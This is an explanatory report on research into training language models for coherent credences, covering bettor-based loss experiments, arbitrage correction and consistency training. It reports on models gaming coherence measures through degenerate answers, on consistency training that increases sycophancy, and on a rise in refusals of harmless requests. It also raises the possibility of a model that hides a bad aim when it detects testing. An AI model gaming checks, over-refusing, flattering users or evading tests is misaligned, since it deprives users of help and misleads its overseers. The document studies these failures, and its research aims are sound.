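Before training anything, Dragonevskiy checked whether small models were incoherent enough to justify the project. He had decided to end it if the median arbitrage profit was below 0.05 for every model. All the medians were below that threshold, ranging from 0 to 0.024 within single formats for four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. But there were larger failures on negation and between formats, which the medians did not show. Between Russian and English formats, the average profit was 0.151 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0.021 for the 3B version and 0.064 for the 7B version, so larger models were not reliably better. He instead made these two failures the new targets. He wrote down new criteria for success before each main experiment, but did not register them externally.

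He then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on yes-or-no questions about facts, with a second term in the loss:

loss = error on the factual questions + λ × bettor's profit

The bettor could bet on a statement and its denial, or on the same statement in two formats. With λ set to 1, the median profit from betting on a new statement and its denial was 0.003, compared with 0.331 for models trained only on the factual questions. The average profit from betting across formats was 0.043, compared with 0.094.

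However, two of the four runs achieved this by becoming uninformative. They did no better than guessing on questions that required chaining several comparisons. Dragonevskiy found two forms of this collapse: in one, every credence moved to 50%, and in the other, the credences became extreme and agreed with one another but were no longer related to the truth.

To prevent this, he added a calibration term, μ × (p − t)², for statements whose truth he knew, where p is the model's credence and t is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. With μ at 0.5, the penalty is 0.125 for a credence of 50% and 0.5 for complete confidence in a falsehood. He also lowered λ to 0.3 and did ten runs.

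| Average over runs | Before training | Facts only | Facts, bettor and calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median profit on negation | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Mean profit between formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Mean profit on transitivity (not trained) | 0.0036 | 0.020 | 0.0015 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55.3% | 83.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy on chains of comparisons | 73.0% | 94.0% | 91.4% |

Eight of the ten runs met his standard for stability, the minimum number he had set. Four more runs with λ back at 1 also kept their accuracy, so the smaller λ doesn't explain the improvement. But in this experiment he also saved each model every 200 steps and kept the version with the best combination of accuracy and coherence. That selection alone could explain why some runs succeeded, so the calibration term may not account for all of the improvement.

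A later experiment used the calibration term without the bettor. The profit between formats was 0.137, no better than after training on facts alone, while the median profit on negation fell from 0.282 to 0.118. The improvement between formats therefore came from the bettor. Supplying correct answers did not make the formats agree on new statements, at least in a short training run on a small model, which is evidence against relying on correct answers alone.

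The benefits partly carried over to patterns the bettor had never used. Training on facts alone made the model worse at transitivity, but adding the bettor prevented this. Adding the bettor also reduced the profit below its starting level, but the profit started so low that this reduction matters less than preventing the damage. In the first experiment, coherence on conjunctions ("A and B") did not improve beyond noise.

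Dragonevskiy repeated the training on Phi-3.5-mini, a model from a different family, and tested it with a Russian phrase for negation not used in training. The profit was 0.0052, compared with 0.126 without the bettor. With the phrase used in training, the profit was practically zero, so part of what the model learned was specific to the wording.

In these experiments, the bettor was given a list of which statements were related. Ordinary text doesn't come with such a list, so Dragonevskiy also trained a small network to find profitable bets. The network divided its money among four genuine bets and four decoys, using only the prices and surface features such as shared words. It learned to put about 75% of its money on the genuine bets, and training against it made the language model about as coherent as training against the original bettor.

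The results for Qwen2.5-7B were less stable. The same training removed the profit on negation and roughly halved the profit between formats, but one of the four runs ended with only 51% accuracy on facts. Accuracy did not collapse in four exploratory runs with different weights.

Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B had combined low incoherence with near-total certainty. Dragonevskiy compared its certainty with that of the other models by measuring how far a credence p was from a coin toss:

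informativeness = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This measure is 0 for a credence of 50% and 1 for complete certainty. Even the 7B model's tenth percentile was at least 0.70, which corresponds to a credence of about 95% or 5%, whereas the 1.5B version was mostly between 0.3 and 0.7. Part of the larger model's apparent gain in coherence was therefore greater confidence, whether or not that confidence was justified. SmolLM3-3B, from another family, was much more confident about real things than invented ones, so larger or newer models needn't all behave like Qwen.

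All these results come from one author's preprint, which no outside expert has reviewed. The models have at most 7 billion parameters, and the test statements mostly come from the same templates as the training statements. The experiments show that training can make a small model's credences agree on statements it hasn't seen, but they don't test free text or any model close to a leading commercial one.

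### Correcting answers without changing the model

Developers can also make a model's answers consistent after it produces them, without changing the model. ArbitrageForecaster, which Paleka and colleagues built around GPT-4o-mini, does this. It replaces the original forecasts with the consistent probabilities that would serve a bettor best against those forecasts. It can then repeat the process on the corrected forecasts. With the negation check, each round doubles the number of forecasts needed, so four rounds require 16 forecasts for one question.

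More rounds made the forecasts more consistent on the checks used in those rounds. The gain was largest for negation, smaller for paraphrase, and smallest for a check that compares the probability of an event with its average probability after a piece of evidence. Correcting for paraphrase after negation did not undo the negation correction. But as the earlier results showed, accuracy and performance on other checks did not reliably improve.

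Dragonevskiy tried a similar correction on Qwen2.5-1.5B. Reconciling statements with their denials raised accuracy from 52.7% to 61.2%, while reconciling formats lowered it from 50.0% to 46.8%. The drop is compatible with the proof that moving credences to the nearest coherent ones always reduces their total squared error. If a true statement gets 0.55 in one format and 0.25 in another, averaging them to 0.40 lowers the total squared error from 0.765 to 0.72. But if a credence above 50% counts as a yes, the model was right in one format before the averaging and is wrong in both after it.

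### Training on other kinds of agreement

Researchers trained models to give consistent answers before anyone used a bettor to do so. Dragonevskiy traces his method partly to Elazar and colleagues, who in 2021 penalised models for answering paraphrases differently. In 2024, Akyürek and colleagues proposed deductive closure training, which concerns the logical consequences of what a model accepts. Pres and colleagues compare it to one round of a procedure that finds the closest answers satisfying a constraint and trains the model towards them. For example, a model that came to accept that Meiji was Japan's last emperor would also have to revise its answers to questions that depend on this. These methods need someone or something to supply the related statements, and they enforce only the relations supplied.

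Other work from 2025 and 2026 tries to make answers independent of cues that shouldn't affect them, such as the user's opinion. According to Pres and colleagues, some of these methods constrain the model's outputs, others its activations, and others how often it shows a behaviour. They also cite a 2026 counterexample by Africa and Mani, who found that consistency training can increase sycophancy in models built for controlled experiments. Training a model to answer consistently doesn't determine which answer it will give. If a model already flatters most users, the easiest way to make it consistent may be to make it flatter all of them.

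Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, trained models to make their descriptions of themselves match their behaviour. They first taught a model to imitate 100 named coins with different biases, meaning chances of landing heads. For half of the coins, the model saw only sequences of flips and never the stated bias. It learned to generate suitable sequences for these coins but described their biases badly. The researchers then rewarded it for stating biases that made its own sequences more probable. On ten coins left out of this training, the R² between the stated biases and the model's actual frequencies of heads rose from 0.24 to 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match. A model trained directly on the true biases of the other coins reached 0.62.

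The second experiment concerned refusals. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct might state that it would not produce discriminatory text and then write some on request. Pres and colleagues tried to remove this inconsistency both by making the model refuse and by making it state that it would comply. Judges based on the same model scored whether each response followed the stated rule.

Training the descriptions worked well on the most direct test, in which Gemini read the model's rules and wrote requests the model would refuse if it followed them. The model refused 36% of these requests before training and 92% afterwards, and it still complied with nearly all the requests its rules allowed.

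Training the behaviour instead cut the success rate of harmful requests on HarmBench, a standard safety test, from 15% to 0.5%. But refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10%, although the paper's summary says there was no substantial increase. Gemini predicted the model's refusals less accurately with the rules than without them, and the gap was wider than before training. When tested on requests that Gemini wrote to match the rules, the model refused 62% of those it should have refused. A comparison model rewarded for good behaviour without any stated rule did slightly better. Training a model's behaviour to match a description may therefore add little to rewarding the behaviour directly.

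None of these methods trains a model on everything that coherence requires. Andrews and Sarkar suggest basing the reward for a group of forecasts on how much arbitrage profit the forecasts allow, which would cover every implication of the probability rules for the chosen events. GPT-OSS-120B was nearly coherent when all the events were in one prompt, so training might get it to account for related events when a user asks about only one. Andrews and Sarkar have not tested this kind of training.

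### How to score well without the property

The collapsed runs and the rise in refusals are examples of a general problem. Each measure of coherence has degenerate solutions, and a solution that one measure excludes may get a perfect score on another.

| Degenerate solution | Measures it passes | Measures it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The same answer to everything, such as "Yes" or "A" | Paraphrase; repeatability; for "A", the ladder test of preferences | Negation; arbitrage profit; accuracy |
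| A credence of 50% in everything | Negation; paraphrase; agreement between formats; repeatability | Conditional probabilities; three or more exclusive outcomes; accuracy |
| Complete certainty, with all answers describing one imaginary world | Logical consistency; arbitrage profit on any set of events; repeatability | Accuracy; calibration |
| Refusing everything | Contradiction tests and arbitrage profit, if they skip missing answers; agreement with a stated rule to refuse; HarmBench | Any test that requires correct or helpful answers |

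A model that assigns a probability of 50% to every statement passes seven of the ten checks of Paleka and colleagues. It fails the two checks on conditional probability. It also fails a check that requires the probability of "A or B" to equal the probability of A plus the probability of "B and not A", since the first is 50% and the sum is 100%.

Models can also satisfy a coherence objective by giving vague answers. In early versions of the refusal experiment, Pres and colleagues found that models often settled on the principle "be safe", which fits almost any behaviour. To discourage this, they asked for rules that specified what the model would and wouldn't write, and used judges with different moral outlooks, who should disagree more about a vague rule than a precise one. They also penalised refusals that the stated rule didn't require. Even so, the method worked less well on Qwen3-8B,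 which complied with the training requests so readily that its rules barely covered refusal.

More checks can exclude constant answers and even odds, but no test of agreement can exclude the imaginary world, because its answers are coherent. Excluding it requires a comparison with known facts. Developers are most interested in coherence where they don't know the facts, because where they do, they would train on the correct answers instead. They have to hope that accuracy on the questions they can check carries over to the rest. In Dragonevskiy's best runs, accuracy on new facts stayed high, which gives some reason for this hope, but those facts resembled the ones in training.

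### Whether more coherence is better

The case for coherence is strongest where people need to predict a model's behaviour. If its answers don't depend on irrelevant wording, testing it in one format helps people predict how it will behave in another. Pres and colleagues argue that a model that could consistently explain its own behaviour would be useful in high-stakes work even if it were somewhat less accurate. They also accept that enforcing consistency could make a model rigid in tasks where it should respond to context, and that nobody yet knows when this drawback outweighs the benefit.

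Consistency can also hide mistakes. Suppose a model tells one nurse in English that a drug is safe in pregnancy and tells another in Russian that it isn't. A hospital that compares the answers will know that one of them is wrong. If the drug is unsafe and training makes the model call it safe in both languages, the model is more coherent, but comparing its answers no longer reveals the error. A calibration term would prevent this only if it covered the drug or taught the model something that carried over to questions about the drug.

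The same problem arises with aims. Andrews points out that a model could satisfy every axiom of rational choice and still have terrible beliefs and goals, so he proposes penalizing incoherence only alongside other training signals. A model that pursued a bad aim in only some conversations might do less damage than one that pursued it in all of them. But testers would be more likely to discover the aim if the model pursued it consistently, unless the model could tell when someone was testing it. Whether coherence makes such a model more dangerous therefore depends partly on how well developers can detect and correct the aim before releasing the model.

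Paleka and colleagues say the possible safety benefits and harms should be settled before anyone trains models on their measures. They also warn that a model could learn to do well on the checks without forecasting any better, and suggest having an adversary keep looking for new checks. This can make agreement harder to fake, but it doesn't show developers which of two conflicting answers to change. If the answers are about a clinic's opening hours, developers can look up the right one before training the model to repeat it. A disputed moral question may have no answer to look up, and training for agreement alone would favour whichever answer was easier to spread across the model's responses.
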